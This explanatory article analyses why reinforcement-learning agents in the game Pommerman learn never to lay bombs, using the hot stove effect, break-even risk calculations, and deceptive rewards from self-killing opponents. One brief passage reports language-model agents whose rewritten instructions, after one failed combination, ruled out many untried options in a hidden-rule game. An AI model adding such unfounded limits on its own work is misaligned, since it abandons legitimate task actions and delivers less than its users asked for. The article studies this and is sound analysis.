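# Over-cautious agents in multi-agent games: how learning to avoid self-harm can remove a useful action

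## What it means for an agent to give up a whole class of actions

Pommerman is a research version of the video game Bomberman. Four computer-controlled players, or agents, walk around a small walled grid and try to blow one another up. Agents that learn by trial and error sometimes learn never to lay a bomb. Such an agent cannot blow itself up and may survive to the end of the game, but it cannot attack anyone, because bombs are the only weapon. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the game, lists this habit among the environment's drawbacks. One of the learners in *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) hid in a corner or between walls and did not explore the board either.

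Many games contain an action, such as placing a bomb, that endangers the agent only in some situations and that the agent needs in order to win. An agent that loses points whenever the action hurts it may stop using the action altogether, which makes it safer but quite possibly worse at the game.

"Self-harm" here means damage to the agent's own piece or unit in the game. Pommerman researchers use the term "suicide", which Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) define in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* as a death caused by the agent's own bomb. "Self-kill" is a plainer term for the same event, and it also covers deaths in other games that result from the agent's own earlier action.

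### The rules of Pommerman

The board is an 11 by 11 grid, and one agent starts in each corner. Each cell is open passage, a rigid wall that can't be destroyed, or a wooden wall that a bomb can clear. Every board has a path between the agents, but wooden walls block it at the start, so an agent that lays no bombs is confined to its part of the board until another agent opens a way out.

At every step, all four agents choose at the same time from six actions: stay put, move up, down, left or right, or lay a bomb. Each agent starts with one bomb, which explodes ten steps after the agent lays it, and the agent then gets it back. Flames spread in a cross for two steps and kill any agent they reach, including the one that laid the bomb. They also set off other bombs within range, so a bomb can explode sooner than an agent expected. Half of the wooden walls hide a power-up: an extra bomb, a longer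 blast, or the ability to kick a bomb along a row.

An agent that lays a bomb must therefore escape the blast. It starts on top of the bomb, cannot step back onto it after leaving, and has ten steps to get out of the cross-shaped area the blast will cover. This is easy on open ground but may be impossible in a dead end.

In free-for-all mode, the last survivor wins. In team mode, agents in diagonally opposite corners play together, and a team wins by destroying both opponents. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024) describes a team setting in which each agent sees only the 9 by 9 area around itself. The game is a draw if neither side has won after 800 steps. Draws are common even among agents that do use bombs. Four copies of SimpleAgent, the rule-based player that comes with the software, tie in about 28 per cent of their games, according to Pommerman's official guide,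 *Getting Started*.

Researchers and hobbyists have changed some of these rules. Softmax's *Pommerman* page describes a league, still matching AI players in 2026, that turns the outer rings of the board into rigid wall partway through the game. This crushes anything standing there, so an agent cannot wait out the game in a corner.

### How a learning agent comes to prefer one action to another

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, which means they act, receive a numerical score, and shift towards behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide, sets out the standard terms. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. In current systems it is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each action. A *reward* is the number the agent receives after a step, and the *return* is the total reward over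 the game. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Designers usually discount rewards that arrive later. Gao and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and multiplied the score by 0.9 for every step of delay. A loss ten steps ahead therefore counts for about 35 per cent of its full weight, and a win a hundred steps ahead for less than 0.003 per cent. A bomb can kill the agent that placed it in ten steps, but may take far longer to contribute to a win.

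The *value of an action* under a given policy is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. The last clause matters a great deal for bombs. Take a two-player game with the scoring just described, and leave the discount aside. Suppose the agent kills itself with probability *p* when it lays a bomb, and wins with probability *w* if it survives, all other games being draws. The value of laying the bomb is then

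−*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*,

while never laying one gives a draw, worth 0. Let *w* be 0.2. An agent that walks about at random after laying the bomb and dies 40 per cent of the time gets a value of −0.28. An agent that has learned to step out of the blast, and dies 2 per cent of the time, gets about +0.18. Both lay the same bomb on the same board. For the clumsy agent bombs would begin to pay only if it won two thirds of the games it survived, so on its present policy it is right to leave them alone. The trouble is that the policy could improve.

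To find out whether an action is useful, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose value it does not yet know. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, describes the simplest method, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with some small probability. Random moves are a poor way to discover that bombs are useful, because after placing a bomb the agent has to make several good moves in a row just to survive.

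Another difficulty is that the basic reward comes only at the end of the game. Designers often add small rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. Huynh and colleagues gave their agent 0.005 for each bomb it placed and 0.1 for each power-up it collected. Gao and colleagues gave theirs 0.001 for stepping onto a cell it had not visited recently, to stop it from camping in one spot. Such rewards can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets points for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly and ignore the match. A known safe form is a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ assigns a score to every state of the game and γ is the discount. This bonus changes the total return only by a constant, so the best policy stays the best. A fixed reward per bomb does not have this guarantee. Huynh and colleagues reduced theirs as the agent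 got better at killing opponents, and trained on the game's result alone in the later stage.

How draws are scored is part of the same design problem. Huynh and colleagues deducted 1 point for a tie, the same as for a death. Sitting still until time runs out is then no better than dying, except that the penalty comes later and so is discounted more. If a draw scored 0, hiding would be worse than winning but clearly better than dying.

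In *self-play* the agent trains against copies of itself or against other learners, so its opponents improve along with it. Huynh and colleagues kept a population of five learners and three fixed rule-based players, and marked a learner for replacement by a stronger one when its win rate fell below 45 per cent. The method depends on some players being dangerous. If every player had given up bombs, nobody would die under the standard rules, and all games would end in draws.

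*Policy-gradient* methods change the policy network directly. After a stretch of play, they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. In the widespread actor-critic form, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the expected return. Two such methods recur in the Pommerman work, A3C and PPO. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) builds on A3C, which runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses corrections from each to update one shared network. PPO limits how far a single round of updates can push the policy. With the setting that Gao and colleagues used, the training objective gives no incentive to move an action's probability by more than a tenth of its previous value. The change is therefore gradual, but it is not confined to the position where things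 went wrong, because one network computes the probabilities for every position. A correction after a fatal bomb in a dead end can also make bombs less likely on open ground.

### Class-level and selective avoidance

An *action class* is the set of all uses of one kind of action, whatever the situation. For example, the class of laying a bomb includes laying one in a dead end and laying one on open ground.

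*Class-level avoidance* means that the agent almost never uses the action class, even where it is safe and useful. For example, an agent next to a wooden wall, with a clear passage behind it and no other bomb nearby, could lay a bomb, walk away and come back to an open path. An agent with class-level avoidance would almost never do this. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) wrote a player by hand that has this property by design. Their SmartRandomNoBomb chooses at random among the moves that a set of safety rules allows, and never lays a bomb. The neural-network team that trained against it never reached a win rate of 20 per cent, and almost all the other games were draws.

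*Selective avoidance* means that the agent avoids an action only when it is too risky in the current situation. For example, under one of the safety rules in *Skynet*, the agent may not lay a bomb while it stands within the blast range of an earlier one, because the earlier bomb would set off the new one early and leave the agent fewer than ten steps to get away. Once the agent has moved out of that range, this rule no longer applies.

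Some agents fall in between. Gao and colleagues also wrote CautiousAgent, which lays a bomb if and only if the bomb is certain to kill an opponent. It still uses bombs, so it has not given up the whole class of actions. But its rule is based on what the bomb will achieve, not on how dangerous the bomb is to its owner, so it passes up harmless bombs that would only clear wood. It was still a tough opponent. The Skynet agent won about 70 per cent of its games against SimpleAgent teams but only about 10 per cent against CautiousAgent teams. Those figures count draws as games not won, so they are better evidence of how hard CautiousAgent is to kill than of how often it wins.

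The two kinds of avoidance differ in how the agent behaves in positions where a bomb would be both safe and useful. Counting bombs is not enough to tell them apart. An agent may lay none in a game because no such position came up, and an agent that has given up bombs may still lay one occasionally through random exploration.

### Competence cost and safety gain

Judging a cautious agent requires comparing it with a *baseline agent*, which the designers train or run without the safety measure in question, such as a penalty for self-kills or a rule that blocks certain moves. The *competence cost* is the fall in wins, return or completed tasks relative to that baseline. The *safety gain* is the fall in the harm the measure was meant to prevent, relative to the same baseline.

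In a hypothetical example, a baseline agent wins 40 of 100 games and kills itself in 30. A cautious version wins 35 and kills itself in 5, so it loses 5 wins and avoids 25 self-kills. A second cautious version lays no bombs, never kills itself and never wins. Compared with the first cautious version, it avoids 5 more self-kills but wins 35 fewer games. Avoiding self-kills can also increase wins, since a self-kill often loses the game.

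Judged only on self-kills, the best possible Pommerman player is one that does nothing, like StaticAgent in *Skynet*, which chooses "stay put" at every step and so never kills itself. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) tested a less artificial case, a search program that simulates possible continuations before each move, against a motionless opponent on a smaller board. The program did not often kill itself, but it scored worse than the A3C learner because it failed to blast the opponent and too many games ended in ties. A table of self-kills would not have shown this weakness. Caution may not be the whole explanation, since the search looked only a limited number of moves ahead and could have missed attacks beyond that range.

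Wins alone are also a misleading signal. In team mode, both partners receive the same result. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent can kill one opponent, blow itself up, and still get full credit if its partner goes on to win, so training may reinforce the self-kill along with the attack.

The choice of opponent can also hide a loss of competence. When SimpleAgent attacks, a player that blocks it diagonally can leave it stuck on its own bomb. Gao and colleagues found it easy to train a network that never lays a bomb and beats SimpleAgent this way. Against that opponent, an agent seems to lose almost nothing by giving up bombs, but the policy did not carry over to other types of opponent.

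## 2001: why a learner stops trying what once hurt it

An agent that stops laying bombs also stops learning what they do. Denrell and March (2001) built a general theory of caution on this point in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argued that ordinary learning can make people and organisations cautious without the traits, such as a dislike of risk, that others usually use to explain their caution.

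A learner repeats what worked and avoids what failed. If it overestimates an option, it keeps choosing it until the results bring the estimate down, but if it underestimates an option, it stops choosing it and gets no new results to correct the estimate. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, hot or cold.

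The bias works against risky options, because their results vary and an unlucky start is common. It also works against new options, which often look worse at first than they are. For an untrained Pommerman agent, laying a bomb is both risky and new.

### A worked example

Suppose a risky option gives +4 or −2 points with equal chance, an average of +1, and a safe option always gives 0. The learner starts with the risky option and keeps choosing it until its average result falls below zero. It then switches to the safe option. Since choosing the safe option teaches it nothing about the risky one, it never goes back.

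The average is below zero exactly when the total is, so it is enough to follow the total. In units of 2 points, each try moves the total up by 2 or down by 1. Let *q* be the chance that the total ever falls one unit below its present level. The learner starts at 0, so *q* is also the chance that it ever drops the risky option. Half the time the first try loses, and the learner quits at once. Otherwise the total rises to 2 and has to fall three units to reach −1. It can only fall one unit at a time, and each of these falls has the same chance *q*. Hence

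*q* = 1/2 + *q*³/2,

which is the same as (*q* − 1)(*q*² + *q* − 1) = 0. The solution *q* = 1 would mean that every learner quits in the end, which is impossible when the total grows by half a unit per try on average. The other positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

About 62 per cent of these learners permanently drop the better option and so continue to underestimate it. Most quit early, with 50 per cent of all learners stopping after one try and another 6 per cent after a win followed by three losses. The remaining 38 per cent keep trying the option, and their averages settle near its true value of +1, so no learner permanently overestimates it.

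The learner's rule does not penalise risk. If the option had given a reward of +1 every time, no learner would have dropped it. Yet someone who saw only the choices would conclude that most of these learners prefer safety.

The odds in this example are fixed, but a bomb's odds improve as the agent becomes more skilled. If a beginner stops using bombs and then learns to dodge those of other players, its old estimate of a bomb's value becomes too low, but it no longer uses bombs and so doesn't correct the estimate. Neural agents can also have primacy bias, an over-reliance on early experience that persists even when they receive new data.

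### What weakens the bias

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. But the learner then also stays longer with options that really are bad.

If the learner must try the risky option ten times before it may quit, the share of learners that ever drop it falls from 62 to about 24 per cent. But if the option is a bad one that pays +2 or −4, averaging −1, the original learner would drop it after 3.2 tries and lose 3.2 points on average. The learner with ten compulsory tries would lose at least 10 on average.

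Occasional random tries also help, but slowly. Suppose a learner that has quit still takes the risky option in one round out of twenty. On average, it needs about 3.2 more tries to bring its total back to zero or above, which takes about 65 rounds. It may then have another unlucky run and quit again.

Slower updating works if the learner starts with a reasonably high estimate of the option's value. If it starts at +1, treated as the result of four earlier tries, a loss on the first real try lowers the estimate only to +0.4, and the chance of ever quitting is *q*³, again about 24 per cent. If it started at 0 instead, a first loss would push the estimate below zero however slowly it updated, and 62 per cent of learners would still quit.

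A learner that sees the payoffs others get from the risky option can correct its mistake without taking the risk itself, because its estimate moves towards +1 whatever it chooses. This works only while another learner is still trying the option. If four such learners start out separately, there is a 15 per cent chance that all of them eventually drop it, leaving no payoffs to observe.

### Learners that cut back without stopping

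Many learners never abandon an option completely. A firm that had a bad experience with graduates of one university may just hire fewer of them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024; first version 2020) proves that choosing an option less often after a bad experience is enough to produce the bias.

In Denrell's main example, payoffs follow a bell curve around a true mean of 0. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Suppose the first two average +1. The ten new results dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, there is only one new result to dilute them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones leave a deeper mark. About 59 per cent of learners end with a negative average. In general, with *k* first samples,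 *h* further samples after a good start and *l* after a bad one, the expected error is

−σ√*k*(*h* − *l*) / [√(2π)(*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. In the example, with σ = 1, this gives −0.14. The error grows in proportion to σ, and it disappears if the learner takes the same number of samples either way. It also fades as the samples accumulate.

These learners take plain averages and ignore how few samples a bad opinion rests on. A Bayesian learner accounts for the number of samples, because it starts from known odds and weighs each new result by the rules of probability. Denrell's paper contains a proof for Bayesian learners given options whose true means were as likely to be positive as negative. Between 53 and 58 per cent of the learners, depending on how noisy the payoffs were, ended up believing that their option's mean was negative. Averaged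 over all learners, the beliefs were exactly right, because the pessimists had less evidence and held less extreme views. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, describes even a rational algorithm as open to the bias, which suggests a broader result than Denrell's, since Bayesian learning has no overall tilt towards pessimism.

Denrell's evidence consists of proofs and simulations of simple learners. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) gives more direct evidence about a widely used algorithm. It studies epsilon-greedy, the simple exploration method from Murphy's overview, with each action judged by its average result so far and random actions becoming rarer over time without ever ending. One action always gave a reward of 0, and the other gave a random reward between −1 and 1. Both rewards are the same on average, yet the probability that the algorithm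 chooses the safe action approaches 1. The algorithm chooses the risky action nearly every round while its total reward is positive, so the total changes quickly. Once the total turns negative, the algorithm rarely chooses that action, so the total changes slowly and tends to stay negative.

When Haupt and Narayanan made the risky action slightly better than the safe one in simulations, the algorithm still avoided it for a long time. It eventually finds the better action because it never stops trying actions at random. A learner therefore loses the action permanently, as in the 62 per cent example, only if it stops trying it or training ends too soon.

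They also tested two fixes. One adds a bonus to the estimate of each action, proportional to √(log *t* / *N*), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *N* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that action. A neglected action looks more and more attractive until the algorithm tries it again. With a large enough bonus, the preference for safety disappears. The other gives more weight to results from actions that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. It worked for two actions when the algorithm explored enough, but failed in a simulation with three actions.

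The bias can also be upward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proved that algorithms that favour whichever option looks best tend to underestimate their options. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) pointed out that this holds for an option and a time fixed in advance. Someone who stops collecting data at a favourable moment, or reports only the option with the highest average, may well get an average that is too high.

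### Experiments with people

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) tested the effect on 42 students in Kyoto. They chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems, and saw only what the chosen button paid. In the first problem, one button paid 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2. The other always paid 3. The students chose the risky button, which paid more on average, 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent in an earlier study of the same problem by other researchers.

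A rival theory is that people rely on small samples in such tasks. A few clicks on the risky button will often include no zero, so the choice looks like 4 points against 3. This should make people prefer the risky button, whereas the hot stove effect should drive them away from it. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies were about equally important and roughly cancelled out. In another problem, the risky button paid 32 points one time in ten, against a sure 3. The students chose it only 22 per cent of the time, but both theories predict that, so the result doesn't favour either.

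This evidence is fairly weak. The key comparison is between two separate groups of people, and Fujikawa had no control group that saw what the other button would have paid. Individual results also varied widely. In the first problem, five students chose the risky button more than 90 per cent of the time, while eight clicked it at most 14 times in 400. Two of those eight never clicked it, so a bad result cannot have put them off.

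Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the effect with a single uncertain option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Their own experiment did have a control group, and it comes closer to the problem of the cold stove. They showed 101 people cartoon bees that differed in four features. Only bees with a particular pair of features, such as both spots and antennae, were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly bee earned 2 cents, and harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10. Each kind of bee always gave the same result.

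Some participants learned how a bee would have affected their score even when they avoided it. In a later test they made the right choice 81.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for those who learned only from the bees they approached. People in the latter group more often followed a rule based on one feature, such as avoiding all spotted bees. Someone who follows that rule is never stung, but also misses the harmless spotted bees and never learns that they are harmless. This is class-level avoidance, though here the two groups did not differ significantly in points earned.

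Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, used the same kind of task to test whether watching someone else helps. Twenty-five people stuck on a one-feature rule watched a computer partner that followed the correct rule. They saw which bees it approached but not what it earned, and about a third of them found the correct rule. None of the 19 stuck learners who continued alone found it. A partner with a different wrong rule helped little, even though it approached bees that the learner was wrongly avoiding.

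### When the learner writes its conclusions down

Language-model agents can make a similar mistake because of their own notes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on text games with hidden rules, including one in which the player combines ingredients to make gems. One agent used Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between games. After a single combination failed, the new instructions ruled out many combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

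Li and colleagues suggest keeping the full record of past games so that the agent can check a rule against the evidence behind it. Their results only partly support this. On the model Kimi K3, agents with full records did at least as well as EvoTest agents, but on Opus 5 the EvoTest agents had higher average and peak scores.

An agent that has given up on an action can learn that it works by happening to try it again. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left agents on a simulated island for thirty hours with no set task and with memory files they could write to. One agent had recorded as a fact that it could not put down a certain rock. Hours later it tried again from a higher spot, and the rock stayed where the agent put it. In a separate test, an agent performed better after the researchers deleted a false belief it had formed on the island.

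## 2018 to 2019: Pommerman agents that learned never to lay a bomb

In 2018, Resnick and colleagues described the never-bomb habit as a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would be better. An agent that never lays bombs and has not learned to escape them would have to start laying them and learn to escape at the same time to improve. If it just starts laying a few bombs, it mostly kills itself, and getting better at escaping its own bombs doesn't help while it lays none.

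Resnick and colleagues tried two standard methods, PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN), against SimpleAgent, the game's rule-based player. DQN trains a network to estimate the value of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Neither method learned to play successfully without a shaped reward and very large batches of play for each update. One reason they gave is that laying bombs is strongly correlated with losing, yet an agent must use bombs well to win. The correlation reflects how beginners handle bombs, but a learner that has only ever played as a beginner has no way to see this.

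Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2018), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL*, had the same trouble in a smaller game, with two players on an 8 by 8 board. DQN and a variant with a memory of earlier steps learned nothing sensible except "coward" strategies without bombs. A3C did learn to blow up a motionless opponent. One possible reason is that A3C's training objective includes a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which makes it harder for the probability of laying a bomb to fall to zero. DQN has no such bonus, and once it rates another action above laying a bomb in every position, it lays bombs only when it explores at random. Kartal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

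The DQN agent in *Automated Gaming Pommerman* hid in corners and lost all five reported games. A second agent, which also learned from recorded games, did lay bombs. Five games are very little evidence, and the other accounts are short too. None gives the number of bombs per game or shows how it changed during training.

### How often a random walk ends in the flames

Gao and colleagues calculated how often an agent that moves at random kills itself with a single bomb. The agent starts on top of its only bomb, which it has just laid. For nine steps it chooses at random among five actions, the four moves and staying put, while nothing else on the board changes. It dies if the flames cover the cell where it ends up.

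There are 5⁹, or 1,953,125, equally likely sequences of nine actions. Instead of listing them, Gao and colleagues count step by step how many sequences lead to each cell. Let *N*(*p*, *t*) be the number of sequences that put the agent on cell *p* after *t* steps. On open ground,

*N*(*p*, *t*) = *N*(*p*, *t* − 1) + the sum of *N*(*q*, *t* − 1) over the four neighbours *q* of *p*,

because the agent either was on *p* already and stayed, or stepped in from a neighbouring cell. The count starts with a single sequence on the agent's own cell. After two steps, 5 of the 25 sequences end where the agent began, 2 end on each neighbouring cell, 2 on each diagonal cell and 1 on each cell two steps away in a straight line. Dividing by 5ᵗ turns the counts into probabilities.

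Walls and the bomb both change the count. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so each wall beside a cell adds one more action that keeps the agent there. An agent that has left the bomb cannot step back onto it, so it is still on the bomb after *t* steps only if every action was to stay put or walk into a wall. With *b* blocked sides, (*b* + 1)ᵗ action sequences meet this condition.

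In the upper left corner of the paper's example board, for instance, the agent can reach eight cells: the bomb's own cell, which has walls on two sides, the two cells next to it, the diagonal cell joining those two, and two more cells beyond each of the adjacent cells. A bomb's starting blast strength of two includes its own cell, so the flames reach only one cell in each direction. After nine steps, 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences leave the agent on the bomb and 358,794 leave it on each of the two adjacent cells, so 737,271 sequences, or 38 per cent, are fatal.

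Gao and colleagues give a probability of 0.39 for this corner and 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38 for the other three. Kartal and colleagues published a map of the probabilities with the same analysis, and it shows why the 0.46 corner is worse. The agent there can move away from the bomb in any of the four directions, but two of them lead into a pocket of three cells, and the flames cover two of those cells.

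To escape from the upper left corner, the agent only has to move twice to reach the diagonal cell and then wait. A random walker often reaches that cell too, but it doesn't reliably stay there.

A random walker is safest in the middle of an empty board, where it dies with probability 0.16, but real games have no such place. The opposite extreme is a corridor between wooden walls with a bomb of strength 10 at one end. The agent has to walk the whole length and turn off at the far end just in time, so only one of the 5⁹ possible move sequences saves it. A random agent would need nearly two million attempts, on average, to escape once. Looking one step ahead hardly helps, because the moves that lead to death look harmless until late. The case is rare, since an agent would need to pick up eight blast power-ups before it could lay such a bomb.

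The calculation is simplified and probably understates the danger. It stops at the moment of the explosion, but flames burn for two steps, and an agent moving at random can still walk into them. It also leaves out the other players' bombs.

### When bombs begin to pay

One bomb rarely decides a game. The agent first has to blast its way through the wood, and Gao and colleagues consider eight bombs a realistic number before it even meets an opponent. Let *x* be the *risk per use*, the probability that one bomb kills the agent that laid it, and let *k* be the agent's *exposure*, the number of bombs it lays in a game. If the risk is the same each time, the agent kills itself with probability

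1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ.

With *x* = 0.4 and *k* = 8, this is about 98 per cent. The agent also gets no basic reward for the bombs it survives.

This formula also shows how low *x* must be for laying bombs to be better than standing still. Suppose a loss scores −1, a draw 0 and a win +1, and, very generously, that an agent that survives its eight bombs always wins. Its chance of surviving them is *S* = (1 − *x*)⁸, so laying them is worth *S* − (1 − *S*) = 2*S* − 1, while standing still is worth 0. Laying bombs is better only if *S* is above one half, so *x* must be below 1 − (1/2)^(1/8), or about 0.083.

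| Risk per bomb | Chance of surviving eight bombs | Value of laying them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (random walk, typical corner) | 1.7% | −0.97 |
| 0.16 (random walk, empty board) | 25% | −0.50 |
| 0.083 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 66% | +0.33 |
| 0.02 | 85% | +0.70 |

Laying eight bombs breaks even when each bomb has an 8.3 per cent chance of killing the agent that laid it. An agent that moves at random would face about twice that risk even on an empty board, and it faces nearly five times that risk in a typical corner. So eight bombs, like a single one, have a negative value for an agent that can't escape and a positive value for one that can. If survivors win only half their games and draw the rest, the break-even risk drops to 4.9 per cent.

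The number of bombs matters just as much. If one bomb were enough to win, the limit would be 50 per cent, and even the random walker would do better with bombs than without. If winning takes four bombs, the limit is 16 per cent. This may be partly why A3C learned to use bombs on the 8 by 8 board, where the agent has less wood to clear and only one opponent to kill.

An untrained agent picks the bomb about one time in six. If each bomb has a 0.4 chance of killing it, the agent dies, on average, with its second or third bomb, roughly 40 steps into a game that can last 800. Training can reduce these deaths by making the agent lay fewer bombs or escape more often. Laying fewer bombs is easier to learn, because lowering the probability of one action helps in nearly every position, while the right escape moves differ from one position to the next.

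The simple change can also happen quickly. If every round of PPO updates cut the probability of laying a bomb by a tenth, the largest cut that Gao and colleagues' PPO setting encourages, that probability would fall from one in six to less than one in 800 after 47 rounds. The agent would then average less than one bomb per full-length game and, as in the hot stove effect, would have almost no escapes to learn from.

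Agents can avoid this outcome. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) describe agents that learned to escape explosions early in training and picked up other skills much more slowly. Their entry, Navocado, was the best learning agent in the 2018 team competition. It also learned to kick an opponent's bomb back towards its owner. Peng and colleagues suggest that kicking may have been a way to get a bomb to the right place. An agent that kicks an opponent's bomb can attack without starting on top of a fresh one, so it avoids much of the risk that the random-walk calculation measures.

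### Does it help to score a draw as a loss?

The break-even point depends on what the agent gets for doing nothing. If standing still is worth *v* instead of 0, bombs pay when 2*S* − 1 is greater than *v*, so the limit on the risk per bomb becomes

1 − ((1 + *v*)/2)^(1/*k*).

Suppose the opponents kill a hiding agent in half of its games and the other half are draws. Then *v* is −0.5, and the limit for eight bombs rises from 8 to 16 per cent. Laying bombs is more attractive against dangerous opponents because hiding from them is less safe.

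Kartal and colleagues point out that the usual Pommerman simulator scores every tie as −1. This can change the ranking of agents a good deal. Against a motionless opponent, their search program won 88 games, killed itself in 4 and tied 108, for an average score of −0.12. If ties had counted as 0, the average would have been +0.42.

When a tie is as bad as a loss, any chance of winning should make laying bombs better than never laying one, but in practice the improvement is too small for the agent to notice. If each bomb carries a 0.4 risk of self-kill, laying eight bombs has an expected reward of −0.97, compared with −1 for a certain tie. The agent has to detect that difference of 0.03 among games that nearly all end in −1. Discounting also discourages laying bombs. With the discount factor of 0.999 in Kartal's experiments, a tie after 800 steps counts as −0.45 at the start of the game, while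 a self-kill after ten steps counts as −0.99, so the agent can more than halve its penalty by staying alive until time runs out.

In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in a free-for-all game on the full board, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for anything else, including a draw. Its opponents were three copies of a search-based agent that had won an earlier competition. When trained with PPO and always started from the normal opening position, the agent learned nothing of note. The strong opponents alone could explain much of this failure, but the result at least shows that removing the reward for hiding does not by itself teach an agent to fight.

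### 400,000 games without a success

In the most direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a PPO network against opponents that never moved or laid a bomb. In free-for-all mode, the network had to kill three of them within 800 steps. In team mode, two learning players had to kill two. The success rate stayed at zero through five days of training and 400,000 games. When Gao and colleagues added a filter that removed moves certain to end in death, the same method learned both tasks.

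Motionless opponents cannot kill the learner or themselves, so in the free-for-all games the learner could die only from its own bombs and never won by luck. The experiment therefore isolates the danger of the agent's own bombs from Pommerman's other difficulties, and this danger was enough to prevent learning. But the agent would have scored zero whether it had given up bombs or kept blowing itself up, and Gao and colleagues do not report how many bombs it laid. The result is therefore stronger evidence for what causes agents to give up bombs altogether than for the claim that this agent did so.

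The network failed even though it received extra rewards, including 0.5 for killing an opponent and 0.01 for each piece of wood it destroyed. The wood rewards were too small to offset the risk of laying a bomb. A starting bomb can destroy at most four pieces of wood, worth 0.04, but laying it risks a full point. The wood alone justifies a bomb only if the chance of losing that point is below 4 per cent, or below 1 per cent if the bomb destroys a single piece.

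The reward for winning was too far away to make up the difference. Laying eight bombs one after another takes at least 80 steps. With the discount of 0.9, a win that far ahead counts for only 0.0002 of a point, while a self-kill counts for 0.35. A discount closer to 1 might have made the agents more likely to learn to lay bombs, but Gao and colleagues did not publish a run that tests this.

### Wins the agent did not earn

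Opponents that do lay bombs create another problem, because they often blow themselves up and the learner then receives +1 for whatever it was doing. Gao and colleagues call such rewards *deceptive*. Kartal and colleagues call these games *false positives*, and call games that the learner loses through its own bomb *false negatives*. A false positive can reinforce hiding in a corner if the agent was hiding when it won. A false negative can discourage good moves, such as approaching the opponent well and laying the bomb in the right place, because the agent then failed to get away.

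False positives also raise the value of doing nothing. Suppose an opponent kills itself in half of all games and the rest are draws. Hiding is worth +0.5, and by the formula above, eight bombs are worth laying only if the risk per bomb is below 3.5 per cent. An agent may therefore be right to avoid bombs against a careless opponent, even if laying them would have been worthwhile against a careful one.

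The student project *Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found this effect by accident. The students trained agents against a randomly moving opponent on 4 by 4, 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 boards, and training unexpectedly converged faster on the larger ones. Recordings of the games showed why. The agents had learned to retreat to a corner and wait for the opponent to kill itself, and the opponent was less likely to lay a bomb near them on a larger board.

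SimpleAgent plays better than that, but it tends to get stuck on its own bomb, which has a similar effect. RBC Borealis, the research institute whose team entered Skynet in the 2018 competition, explains that when two agents try to enter the same cell, the game sends both back. A learner that keeps moving towards the same cell as SimpleAgent can therefore hold it in place until the bomb explodes.

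RBC Borealis calls this policy optimal against SimpleAgent, so the learner has no reason to lay bombs. In the games against motionless opponents, by contrast, the agent avoided bombs because they were too dangerous for an unskilled agent. Better escape skills would help that agent, but the one trained against SimpleAgent would need an opponent that does not fall for the trick to have a reason to start bombing.

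SimpleAgent seems to lay too many bombs. Once it has collected several extra ones, it can set off chain explosions and kill itself more often. The Borealis team suspected that it would play better if it laid fewer, so they entered a cautious version. RBC Borealis describes this version as SimpleAgent without bombs, while the *Skynet* paper describes the related CautiousAgent as laying a bomb only when a kill is certain. The cautious team finished seventh in a competition with 25 participants. One tournament doesn't show how much caution helped, and the walls closed in during the game, which could kill opponents without any bomb. But the result fits the break-even calculation, in which a player whose bombs often kill it can improve by laying fewer.

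Deceptive rewards were still a concern years later. Huynh and colleagues listed false positives among the main difficulties of Pommerman in 2024.

### What a partner does to the reward

Team play makes it even harder to connect a reward with the behaviour that earned it. If one agent kills both opponents while its partner sits in a corner, both are rewarded for winning, and training reinforces the partner's idleness. Gao and colleagues note this in *Skynet*, along with the opposite error, in which an agent blows itself up but still gets full credit when its team wins.

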